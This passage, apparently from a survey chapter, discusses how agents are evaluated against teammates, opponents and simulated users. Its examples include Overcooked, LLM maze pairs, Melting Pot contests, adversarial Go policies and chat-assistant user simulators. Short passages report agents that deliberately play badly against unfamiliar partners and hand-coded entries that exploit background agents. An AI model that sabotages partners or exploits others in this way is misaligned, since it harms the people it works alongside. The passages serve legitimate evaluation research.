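*CooT* (2025) reports a similar test in which an agent played a few episodes with one partner and then suddenly met another with different preferences. The agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and at most six, to reach its normal performance with the new partner.

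In both tests, the evaluator decides when the partner changes. A human partner may change in response to what the agent has just done, which is harder to handle. For example, the cook may notice that the agent is also fetching onions just as the agent concludes that the cook is handling them. If both then switch to plates, nobody fetches onions, even though each was right about what the other was doing.

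In principle, HBA can handle a teammate that adapts, because a type may be any program that takes the whole history of the game as input, including one that learns. A teammate that adapts by a known rule therefore still counts as a single unchanging type. But the designer has to anticipate that rule and include it in the list of types. Finding out how a teammate adapts can also be risky. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a player who cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent fails to cooperate even once, the player may refuse to cooperate from then on, with a probability of either 10% or 50%. The agent can't learn which probability applies without risking the whole partnership.

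### When both sides adapt

Mirsky and colleagues concluded in 2022 that existing methods, with the notable exception of HBA, weren't designed for adaptive teammates. A game from Hammond and colleagues illustrates the danger of testing such methods only with fixed teammates. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. They then see which lever the other pulled and play again.

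One version of the game has ten rounds, and the players happen to choose different levers in the first. A *persister* always pulls the same lever. A *copier* pulls the lever its partner pulled last. A *coin-tosser* either copies its partner or repeats its own last choice, with equal probability. The table shows each pair's expected points.

| | With a persister | With a copier | With a coin-tosser |
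|---|---|---|---|
| Persister | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Copier | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Coin-tosser | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the test uses only fixed teammates, who stick to their levers, the copier is the best agent, with 9 points. But two copiers swap levers in every round and never score. The coin-tosser does equally well with every teammate. Its chance of remaining unmatched halves each round, so over the nine remaining rounds it expects $\sum_{k=1}^{9}(1-2^{-k})\approx 8$ points, about one fewer than the copier scores with a fixed teammate.

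More persisters wouldn't change the ranking, even if they covered all ten levers. The evaluator needs at least one teammate that moves towards the agent.

Some newer work trains and tests agents with fixed teammates. *NestRL* uses a cooking game in which two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking. It first trains a set of partners to adjust to several fixed, hand-designed policies, then freezes what those partners have learned and trains the agent with them. A frozen partner can still adapt during a game, because it responds to what it has observed of the agent so far. But it can't develop a private signal with the agent that no stranger would understand, which often happens when two agents learn together.

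*NestRL* cites a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Designers therefore have to assume something about how partners adapt. *NestRL* assumes a partner who adjusts to the agent without considering that the agent is adjusting too. Its agents learned both to wait and to take the initiative, and in a study with 25 people they completed more tasks than competing agents. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the paper acknowledges that humans may adapt in other ways.

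An agent trained with a varied population of teammates may not learn to adapt to each one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that an agent trained as the best response to a whole population tends to become a "static generalist", which uses one compromise policy with every teammate. That policy could still score well in a test with a fixed pool of similar teammates.

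### Leading and waiting

An agent can sometimes do best by helping its teammate play better. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns choosing among three slot machines. The teacher knows each machine's average payout. The learner can't use the best machine, and always chooses whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far.

For instance, three machines might give 10, 8 and 4 points on average. The learner has tried the 8-point and 4-point machines once each and, by bad luck, received 3 points from the first and 4 from the second, so it keeps choosing the worse one. The teacher can give up an average of 2 points by playing the 8-point machine once instead of the 10-point one. If that play yields 8, the learner sees an average of 5.5 for that machine, switches to it, and earns about 4 points more on each later turn. A 2013 follow-up, Stone,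 Kaminka and colleagues' *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, studies this kind of influence in its own right.

The game can test leadership even though the learner follows a fixed rule, because that rule responds to the teacher's example. If the learner ignored the example, teaching would lose 2 points and gain nothing, and the evaluator would rank a selfish agent above a helpful one. So a teammate that doesn't learn can be enough, provided it responds to the kind of help being tested.

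Fixed teammates can hide an agent's reluctance to go first in the same way. In level-based foraging, a standard test in which players on a grid collect food that may be too heavy for one player alone, an agent can do well by following its partner to each item. The *JaxAHT* library supplies 12 hand-written teammates for this game. Six choose the order in which to collect the food before the game begins, and five choose the next item as they go. The twelfth, called "Entitled", picks two squares beside an item and waits until the agent has stepped onto one of them.

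An agent that always waits for others to move first would get stuck with the twelfth teammate, which also waits. If all 12 teammates counted equally and the agent did perfectly with the other 11, it would still score 0.92. Two such agents paired together would achieve nothing. The evaluator can easily detect this failure by reporting the result with the waiting teammate separately.

### Overcooked and human partners

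Much of the evidence about human partners comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver dishes in a cramped kitchen. Micah Carroll and colleagues made it a standard test in 2019 with *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Agents that had trained together did well with each other but had developed habits that didn't work with people. The experiments compared how agents performed with a copy of themselves, a program trained to imitate recorded human players, and a live person. Carroll and colleagues also released the recordings, which developers still use to build human-like partners.

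An imitation of a human is still a fixed teammate and, like learned traffic, may react badly to situations missing from its recordings. If the agent blocks a doorway, a person will try another route after a few seconds and may remember the problem next time, but the imitation may keep pushing.

More recent studies use both simulated and human partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests agents with a model that imitates humans and then with 40 participants in real time. Besides the score, it reports the number of blocked movements per delivery and participants' ratings, from one to seven, of how smoothly they worked with the agent. These measures are useful because a patient human can keep the score up by compensating for a clumsy agent, but will probably notice having to do so.

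Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge for Hanabi in 2025. According to *JaxAHT*, it provides imitation players trained on about 100,000 human games and lets developers reach them only through an evaluation service. This restriction makes it harder to train an agent on the test partners. Live partners are still needed, because the imitation players haven't necessarily learned how people adjust to an unfamiliar teammate.

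It is still uncertain whether agents rank in the same order with people as they do in cross-play. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026) builds partners with human-like limits on perception and movement, and its developers plan a study with people to test this. In preliminary results, these partners behaved roughly like real players but varied less. Agents trained with them matched the strongest rivals in cross-play. When the developers changed how they generated the test partners, these agents kept their scores, while agents from two standard population-based training methods did worse. A good cross-play score can thus depend on how closely the test partners resemble those in training.

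### Choosing teammates that need different responses

Two teammates can behave differently without testing different skills. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game in which two players on a five-by-five grid earn a reward by meeting in a corner. A pool of teammates may take many different routes to the same corner, differences that Rahman and colleagues call superficial. The agent can succeed with all of these teammates by going to that corner itself, and it learns nothing about teammates who prefer another corner.

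They propose to measure diversity by the responses that teammates require. Let $C_{ij}$ be the return when teammate $i$ plays with the best response to teammate $j$. Then

$$\text{BRDiv}=\sum_i C_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}\big[(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+(C_{ii}-C_{ji})\big]$$

The first sum is higher when each teammate can score well with the right partner. The second is higher when the best partner for one teammate does badly with another. In the kitchen example, the clockwise and anticlockwise partners give a total of 1,020. Two clockwise partners whose best scores are also 200 and 180 give 380, because their best responses are interchangeable.

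The researchers used this measure to generate training teammates for three games, then tested the resulting agents with hand-written teammates they hadn't trained with. In the corner game and in level-based foraging, agents whose training pools had a higher BRDiv tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. In a cooking game, the method did worse than the other methods with teammates that could do only part of the task, such as chopping or delivering.

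This may be because the formula's first sum favours teammates that can achieve high scores, so the agent rarely practises with weak ones. A test pool chosen by the same formula would also contain few weak teammates. Training for diversity can also produce sabotage, because a program can lower the off-diagonal scores by recognising an unfamiliar partner and deliberately playing badly. *JaxAHT* includes a method, CoMeDi, that is meant to prevent this by also training teammates to cooperate from situations that arise when partners with incompatible habits play together.

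*JaxAHT* checks its test teammates in three ways. It measures a teammate's quality by the highest return that any partner has achieved with it. To measure diversity, it follows BRDiv in comparing the return each teammate gets with its own best response to the return it gets with the best responses to other teammates. It also trains a classifier to identify each pair from its observations and actions. The classifier can catch teammates that behave almost identically but seem from their returns to need different partners, which can happen when each best response fails on slightly unfamiliar behavior.

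These checks make the pool much more informative, but none measures whether a teammate gives up its own plan when the agent insists on another, so a pool could pass all three even if every teammate sticks to its own plan.

The library's benchmark also suggests that some games barely test adaptation. Its developers compared PPO, a standard learning method, with LIAM and MeLIBA, two methods that explicitly model the teammate. All three did about equally well in level-based foraging, and PPO was clearly better in a small version of Hanabi. MeLIBA was substantially better in Overcooked, where one cook may need to carry onions while the other delivers dishes. PPO may have matched the other methods in foraging because PPO agents with memory learn to model teammates without being explicitly trained to, or because the game seldom requires it. Testing an agent without memory could distinguish these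 explanations. If that agent also does well, a high score in the game is poor evidence of adaptation.

### Language models in pairs

Language models can negotiate with a stranger in plain words, which should make cooperation easier. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes with walls on 30% of the squares and a shortest route of about seven to nine steps. Each model in a pair saw a map with half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move, had up to 50 turns, and received no instructions on how to describe positions.

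The score is $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that ends two steps from the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75. Because the models could write in any format, another model read each transcript and extracted the agreed route.

For comparison, each model also attempted mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. The second condition separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of cooperating. With the full map, half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did much worse with the two half-maps. Almost all did reliably worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study, so we can learn little about today's best systems from its scores, but the design is still a good way to isolate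 cooperation.

Copies of one model can misunderstand each other even though they have the same training. A maze can be described in several equally good ways, and being identical doesn't ensure that the copies choose the same one. Two copiers at the levers have the same difficulty. In one run, a copy of grok-3 gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the second copy had no immediate sign of the mix-up.

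Some partners hide a candidate's mistakes by correcting them. Grok-3-mini scored nearly as well with other models as with a copy of itself, partly because it challenged wrong moves. When gemini-2.5-flash wrongly rejected a move, grok-3-mini compared their maps and asked whether they now agreed, and gemini-2.5-flash corrected itself. If an evaluator paired every candidate with grok-3-mini, careless candidates would look better than they are. A candidate that makes an error in 20% of games will fail in only 2% if its partner catches nine out of ten errors. The evaluator can count the corrections or use a second partner that accepts whatever the candidate proposes.

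The models also adopted each other's habits, so their score depended on which one spoke first. The strong model o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke first, it set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it partly copied the other model's looser style and planned only the next few steps.

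Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over. The result improved substantially, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given away the route. When o3 joined later instead, it helped less the longer the two weak models had already been talking. A test with a fixed teammate would have missed this effect, because no opening message could have changed how the teammate described the maze. A test with responsive partners can also miss it if the same model always speaks first, so the evaluator should run every pair in both orders.

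## Frozen populations, and opponents trained against the agent

The players in the cooking and maze tests all had the same goal. Drivers, traders and negotiators share only some of their goals, so an agent can do well among them by cooperating or by taking advantage of them. Researchers can test such an agent by putting it in a group of trained programs it has never encountered.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of 21 multiplayer video games. A developer trains a *focal population*, the agents under test, in one of the games. The evaluator then fills some of the places with a *background population* of agents that trained separately from the focal agents and no longer learn. In "visitor" scenarios, the background agents are in the majority, and the focal agents have to pick up their habits.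 In "resident" scenarios, the focal agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few background agents. A third kind of test, "universalization", fills every place with a copy of the same focal agent.

The researchers train a background agent by rewarding it for one kind of event, such as picking up a certain item, until it has the habit they want. For more complicated behaviour, they link several habits with simple if-then code. One such agent cleans a shared river only while other players are cleaning it. The researchers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and discard any that lack the intended habit.

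### A visit to seven cooperators

One scenario uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Eight players walk around a map collecting green items, which stand for cooperating, and red items, which stand for defecting. When one player zaps another, both receive rewards that depend on what the two are carrying, as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
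| Defect | 4 | 1 |

The player who earns less loses its items and leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps. The winner keeps its items and can immediately interact with another player.

In this scenario a single focal agent visits seven background agents that nearly always cooperate. Its score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where $R$ is the focal agents' average return and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns of any agent in that scenario. The lowest here was 1.9, from a program that acts at random. The highest was 55.7, from an "exploiter" that had trained in this very scenario. An agent trained with A3C, a standard learning method, to maximize its own reward earned 30.9, for a score of 0.54. A "prosocial" version, trained to maximize the average reward of all players, earned 5.7 and scored 0.07.

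The scenario is designed to reward exploitation. Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor should defect against these cooperators, which is correct when the other players never retaliate. But a developer who uses the score to judge how the agent would do among people makes the same mistake as one who trusts a planner because IDM cars braked for it. When every player was a copy of the same agent, the selfish version earned 7.1 and the prosocial version earned 19.1.

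Another game, based on Chicken, is closer to a merge. Each player either pushes or yields. If one pushes and the other yields, the player who pushes gets 5 and the player who yields gets 2. If both yield, they get 3 each, and if both push, they get nothing.

| Test | A3C | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting seven players who yield | 70.2 | 76.7 | 26.4 |
| Five residents, three visitors who push | 11.9 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
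| Every player a copy of the agent | 14.8 | 11.5 | 21.1 |

V-MPO, another learning method, earned the most from players who yield and the least in the other two tests. Each method had only one training run per game, so the small differences may be due to chance. The prosocial agent's move from last place in the first row to first place in the third is harder to explain by chance.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

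Frozen agents can still react. Melting Pot includes "grim reciprocators", which cooperate until a partner has defected against them twice and then defect for the rest of the episode. They cooperate with the same partner again in the next episode because they can't learn from the previous one.

A simpler game shows why this matters. Two players play ten rounds with the same payoffs as before. Some opponents always cooperate. Others play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

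| Agent | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 40 | 13 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| Plays tit-for-tat, but defects in round ten | 31 | 31 |

Against tit-for-tat, the defector earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. If a share $c$ of the population cooperates unconditionally, the defector averages $13+27c$ points, which is more than 30 when $c$ exceeds about 63%. The evaluator's choice of population therefore determines whether the defector beats the tit-for-tat player.

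The agent in the last row gains a point by defecting when its partner has no time left to retaliate. Leibo and colleagues suggest the same tactic against their grim reciprocators, since every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps. The tactic works only if partners don't remember the defection in later episodes.

Now the population learns. At first 80% of its members cooperate unconditionally and 20% play tit-for-tat. After each match, half of the remaining unconditional cooperators switch to tit-for-tat.

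| | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 | Match 4 | Match 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | |
| Defector, learning population | 34.6 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 14.4 | 106.9 |
| Defector, frozen population | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 173 |
| Tit-for-tat player, either population | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |

The defector wins easily in the frozen population, but in the learning one it has fallen behind by the end of the second match. Running the frozen test a thousand times would only make the estimate of 34.6 more precise, because the opponents meet the defector for the first time in every run.

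### Two contests

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 contest that used four of the Melting Pot games. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then scored 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes of each, and ranked them by the average return of their focal agents. Eight teams beat the best earlier result in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version of the suite.

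The winning team wrote a policy by hand for each game and included code to tell focal players from background players. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents badly off, and that this was worst among the hand-written entries. One video shows two focal agents eliminating the only background agent and then sharing the territory. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between the two groups, and they hadn't considered hand-written agents.

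Leibo and colleagues had already proposed checking for this in 2021 by also measuring the background agents' returns, but the contest didn't use that measure in its ranking. The held-out scenarios also weren't entirely held out, because teams could adjust their entries during a ten-day practice phase after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked which skills the high scores reflected. Each scenario has labels for the social skills it demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. From these labels and the scores, they estimated how well each entry did when a scenario demanded a skill and when it demanded none. The leading entries did especially well where no social skill was needed, while some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough because some skills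 appear in only a few scenarios, but they agree with what the organisers saw in the videos.

In 2024, the same organisers and others ran a successor for language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and competed in a reality show. They wrote their intended actions in plain English, and a program called the game master determined the results. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so their entries differed only in the code around it, which handled things like memory and planning.

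The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five entries did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". These scores are weak evidence about today's models, which are far stronger than Gemma 2.

The change in ranking between the two stages is more informative. In the first stage, the entries played against background agents that the organisers had designed. In the second, the top five entries and the baseline played one another. The organisers compared them by Elo rating, the system used in chess.

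| Entry | Rank among background agents | Rank in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1st of 26 | 6th of 6 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4th of 26 | 1st of 6 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16th of 26 | 5th of 6 |

The entry that led the first stage finished last in cross-play, below the baseline. Its last place depends somewhat on the method, since three other methods ranked it fourth of the six. Its first-stage lead over taehun_cgcal was also only 24 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the time. But taehun_cgcal came first in cross-play by all four methods, and an evaluator who had stopped after the first stage would have given the prize to the first-stage leader instead.

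### Who is in the pool

An average over a population can change even if no agent in it changes. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, illustrate one reason with three Go programs. Two are versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network (V here) and one its policy network (P), and the third is an older program, Zen. V beats P in 70% of games, P beats Zen in 100%, and Zen beats V in 60%, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

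Elo ratings can't represent this. Each player gets a single number $r$, and the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

so if P has a higher rating than V, P must be the favourite. Using ratings from a larger set of eight programs, Elo gave P a 59% chance of beating V. The true figure was 30%.

Suppose an evaluator ranks the three programs by average win rate and adds copies of V to the pool. Copies of V beat each other half the time.

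| Copies of V in the pool | V's average | P's average | Zen's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 30% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 45% |
| 7 | 51.3% | 38.8% | 52.5% |

Each row has a different winner. Few evaluators would enter seven exact copies of one program, but a background population may well contain seven agents that trained the same way and share a weakness.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called *Nash averaging*. Imagine that two people each secretly pick a program from the pool and the programs then play. Let $A_{ij}$ be the margin by which program $i$ beats program $j$, so that $A_{VP}=0.7-0.3=0.4$. (Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds for win rates, but P's perfect record against Zen would make that infinite.) At a Nash equilibrium, each person picks programs with probabilities $q^*$ such that no other choice would do better against them. If there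 are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. A program's rating is its average margin against this mix:

$$r=A\,q^*$$

For the three Go programs, $q^*$ is 62.5% V, 12.5% P and 25% Zen. Against that mix, V's margin is $0.125\times0.4-0.25\times0.2=0$, and the other two margins are also zero. So the method rates all three as equal, which seems right for a cycle. If the pool contains three copies of V, they share the 62.5% and no rating changes.

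This solves the problem of copies but has drawbacks. As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out, the equilibrium may give weight to only a few members of the pool, so the rating ignores most of the data. The evaluator also can't choose to give some members more weight than others, which is a serious problem for a driving test. If 90% of drivers brake for a merging car and 10% don't, those proportions matter, and a method that ignores copies discards them. Nash averaging is also designed for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, unlike most traffic and nearly all teamwork. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), attempts to extend it to other games don't always keep the protection against copies. And as with recorded drives, no weighting can make up for an opponent who isn't in the pool.

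### Training an opponent to win

An evaluator can look for an opponent that the frozen population lacks by training one against the agent. The agent under test is frozen while the counterpart learns, which reverses the usual arrangement.

*Exploitability* measures how much an agent could lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

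$$e(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, as before, and $v$ is what a perfect player could guarantee. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take turns to move first, $v$ is one half. V wins only 40% of its games against Zen, so its exploitability is at least 0.1. P's is at least 0.2, and Zen's is 0.5, the maximum.

The figures for V and P are lower bounds, because the minimum covers every possible opponent, including ones nobody has written yet. Similarly, a trained opponent that wins proves the agent has a weakness, but if it fails, a better one might still succeed.

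In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and trained an adversary solely to beat it. When planning a move, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict the reply. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.47 or more out of a possible 0.5.

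The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards, and human amateurs beat it easily. KataGo beats amateurs but loses to the adversary, so the three form another cycle. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. A pool of strong conventional players would probably never have revealed this weakness, because they had no reason to play this way.

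Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was a version of KataGo trained on positions from the known attack. The second alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to beat them. The third used a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the old adversary, but new adversaries trained against each defended program won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Testing a defence only against old adversaries therefore gives little evidence that it will stop new ones.

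### Does the worst opponent exist?

People can learn to use an attack found by an opponent trained against a program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player on the research team, learned the ring attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. For Go, this weakens the common objection that an opponent built to find one program's blind spot may be unlike anyone the program will meet. Where people stand to gain from beating an agent, as in games, bargaining or fraud, some of them will look for its weaknesses and tell others.

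The objection is much stronger for driving. Any car can ram a stationary one, so every planner scores terribly against the worst possible counterpart, and the scores don't separate good planners from bad ones. The evaluator has to restrict the search to counterparts that could plausibly exist, and the result then depends on which ones the evaluator considers plausible.

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of ordinary traffic, learned from recorded driving, and adds a switch that turns a chosen car into an attacker. At most two cars per scene may attack. The attackers trained against a frozen planner called Plan-R1. To work out each attacker's contribution, the researchers switched it back to normal driving and measured how far the planner's result recovered. They then tested seven planners on Test14-hard, the set of difficult nuPlan scenes used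 in the comparison of learned traffic models.

| Planner | Ordinary learned traffic | With attackers |
|---|---|---|
| AWM-Planner | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| PLUTO | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| Plan-R1 | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 70.8 | 68.1 |
| PlanTF | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| IDM with lane changes | 55.6 | 53.2 |

The attackers lowered every planner's score, by 2.8 points on average, but did not change the ranking. They mainly obstructed the planners, and most of the loss came from slower progress and smaller safety margins. Collision scores barely changed, and improved slightly for PlanTF and PDM-Closed.

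This effect is small compared with KataGo's collapse. It is also smaller than the effect of replacing one ordinary traffic model with another. On the same set of scenes, PlanTF scored 15 points higher among the learned cars of *nuPlan-R* than among SMART cars. The planners may cope well with plausible attacks, or the restricted search may have missed the worst ones. Nie and colleagues found that more aggressive attack methods did more damage but produced less realistic driving. Reporting the damage at several levels of realism would be more useful than reporting a single worst case.

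AWM-Planner is Plan-R1 after further training against the attackers. It did better than Plan-R1 on most ordinary tests, and the attackers lowered its score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 for Plan-R1. But those attackers had learned to disrupt Plan-R1. In the Go experiments, defended programs also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones. Nie and colleagues trained the attackers once and the planner once, partly because when both sides kept learning, training took more than twice the computing time and one run in three failed. Freezing AWM-Planner and training a new set of attackers against it would be a fairer test.

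## Scripted, replayed and simulated users

In a test of a chat assistant, the counterpart is the user. A user who can't respond to the assistant causes much the same problems as traffic that can't respond to a vehicle under test, but the problems are harder to spot, because a replayed message may still read well when it ignores what the assistant just said. A replayed car that ignores the vehicle under test may visibly drive into it.

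Suppose that in a recorded conversation, a customer asked a shop to take back her kettle. She had bought two, so the agent asked whether she meant the one from March or the one from May. She answered, "The second one, please," and later received a refund. A new agent is now tested by replaying her messages. It checks the account first, sees that only the May kettle can still be returned, and asks instead whether she would like a refund or a replacement. The replayed customer answers, "The second one, please." The agent orders a replacement and fails the test, although a real customer would have asked for the refund.

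Replay can also hide a mistake. If the customer gave her order number only because the original agent asked for it, a new agent that doesn't ask will receive it anyway.

Evaluators supply the user in four main ways.

| Method | Who writes the agent's earlier replies | What the user's next line depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | Another model or a person, in advance | Nothing, because the test ends after one reply |
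| Replay | The agent under test | What another agent said in an earlier conversation |
| Fixed templates | The agent under test | A schedule that the evaluator wrote |
| Reactive simulator | The agent under test | The agent's latest reply and the simulator's instructions |

Scoring only the last reply would avoid the mix-up over the kettle, because the new agent would receive the whole recorded conversation, including the question about March and May, and would only have to act on the answer. But the score wouldn't show whether the agent would have asked a sensible question itself. A templated customer might say at her second turn that she wants a refund for the May kettle, whatever the agent has just asked. A reactive simulator would answer the question about refunds.

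*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tests voice assistants by scoring their last reply to a fixed conversation history. It contains 452 conversations from 47 speakers, each three to eight turns long. The model receives the user's recorded speech and the text of the earlier replies, and answers only the final turn. Gosai and colleagues decided against replay because even a slightly different first reply can make the later recorded turns, and the criteria for scoring them, meaningless.

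Gosai and colleagues give every model exactly the same input, but the earlier replies in that input aren't the model's own. Each speaker talked to either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until it made a mistake, and the test covers the turn where that happened. A different model might have made a mistake two turns earlier, and the test would miss it. They also score consistency, which includes standing by a correct statement when the user questions it without good reason. Because the history is fixed, the model has to defend a statement that another model made.

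### The same cases with four kinds of user

*TurnFlow* compares all four methods on the same cases. In its scenarios, the user's requirements change or pile up over several turns, and the verdict depends only on the assistant's final reply. In one, the owner of a bakery with two part-time employees plans a partnership with a coffee shop. The owner then adds daily deliveries at 6 am, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the assistant has to point out that the bakery can't do all this.

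| Method | Passed, out of 200 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 65 | 32.5% |
| Replay | 70 | 35.0% |
| Reactive simulator | 73 | 36.5% |
| Fixed templates | 87 | 43.5% |

Replay and the reactive simulator differ by only three cases. Each rate has a margin of error of about seven points, although using the same cases for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The templates probably made the test easier because they stated each fact plainly at its scheduled turn, while the simulator sometimes left a fact out, stated it less directly or mentioned it at a different point.

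Judging by these averages, replay looks like a good substitute for the simulator. The developers then tested whether one model's recorded conversation works for another. They picked cases where one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the simulator. They replayed the user's lines from one model's conversation to the other model and checked whether its pass-or-fail verdict changed. In a second version, they gave the other model the whole conversation, including the first model's replies, and scored only its last reply.

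| What the model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Verdicts changed when a model's own conversation was reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's user lines | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model's whole conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Replaying a model's own user lines almost never changed the result, while replaying another model's lines changed it about half the time. These changes went in both directions, so they largely cancel out in an average.

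For example, suppose models A and B each talk to live simulated users in 100 cases. Both pass 30, A alone passes 15, B alone passes 5, and both fail the rest, so A scores 45 and B scores 35. The evaluator then replays the users from A's conversations to B. If verdicts change at the rates in the table, but only where the models disagreed, B gains about seven passes and loses about three. Ten of its verdicts change, but its score rises only to about 39, which cuts A's lead from ten points to six. If the evaluator instead replays B's users to A, A's score falls to about 39 and its lead shrinks to four points. Replay therefore makes the models look more alike than they are, by an amount that depends on whose conversations the evaluator recorded.

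This matters more than the small differences between the averages because developers usually want to know which of two models is better, or which conversations go wrong so that they can fix them. Borrowed user lines can mislead them about both.

The rates of about half apply only to the selected cases, many of which may have been borderline. The two models' verdicts differed in every selected case, so any change had to be towards the other model's verdict. The evidence that borrowed lines matter is therefore the contrast with 3.6%. The percentages are consistent with samples of 48 pairs in each direction, which would give margins of error of about 14 points, far smaller than the contrast.

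A more serious gap is that the developers used each model's old conversation as the control instead of running a new one with the simulator. A new live conversation would also contain different user lines, and that alone might change some verdicts. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect comes from using user lines from another model's conversation and how much comes from using any new set of lines. Either way, a verdict from replay depends heavily on which recorded conversation the evaluator uses.

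A further test by the same developers shows how much the course of a conversation can matter. They took cases that models consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final question into one message. The models then passed 81% of the cases about keeping track of changing restrictions and 78% of those about conflicting constraints, but only one of 64 cases in which the right answer was to question a plan the user had already begun to carry out. Failures of this last kind seem to have little to do with how the user revealed the facts.

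### Keeping a simulated user on track

A simulated user that is free to say anything can ruin a test. *TurnFlow* compared three ways of controlling the same language model in 40 scenarios. It counted a conversation as sound only if the user revealed the necessary facts, asked the intended final question and didn't give away the answer or contradict the scenario.

- With the whole scenario and freedom to decide what to reveal, the model produced 3 sound conversations out of 40.
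- With a fixed action for each turn, which the model only put into words, it produced 14.
- With actions that depended on the assistant's last reply, it produced 35.

In one scenario, a parent has to choose a children's camp that costs no more than 500 yuan and doesn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. One camp meets both conditions, and another is more attractive but breaks them. The free simulator moved the swimming lesson and raised the budget, which made the wrong camp acceptable. The simulator with fixed actions said that only the right camp would do, then picked the other one in its last message. A pass or a failure in either conversation would have been very weak evidence about the agent.

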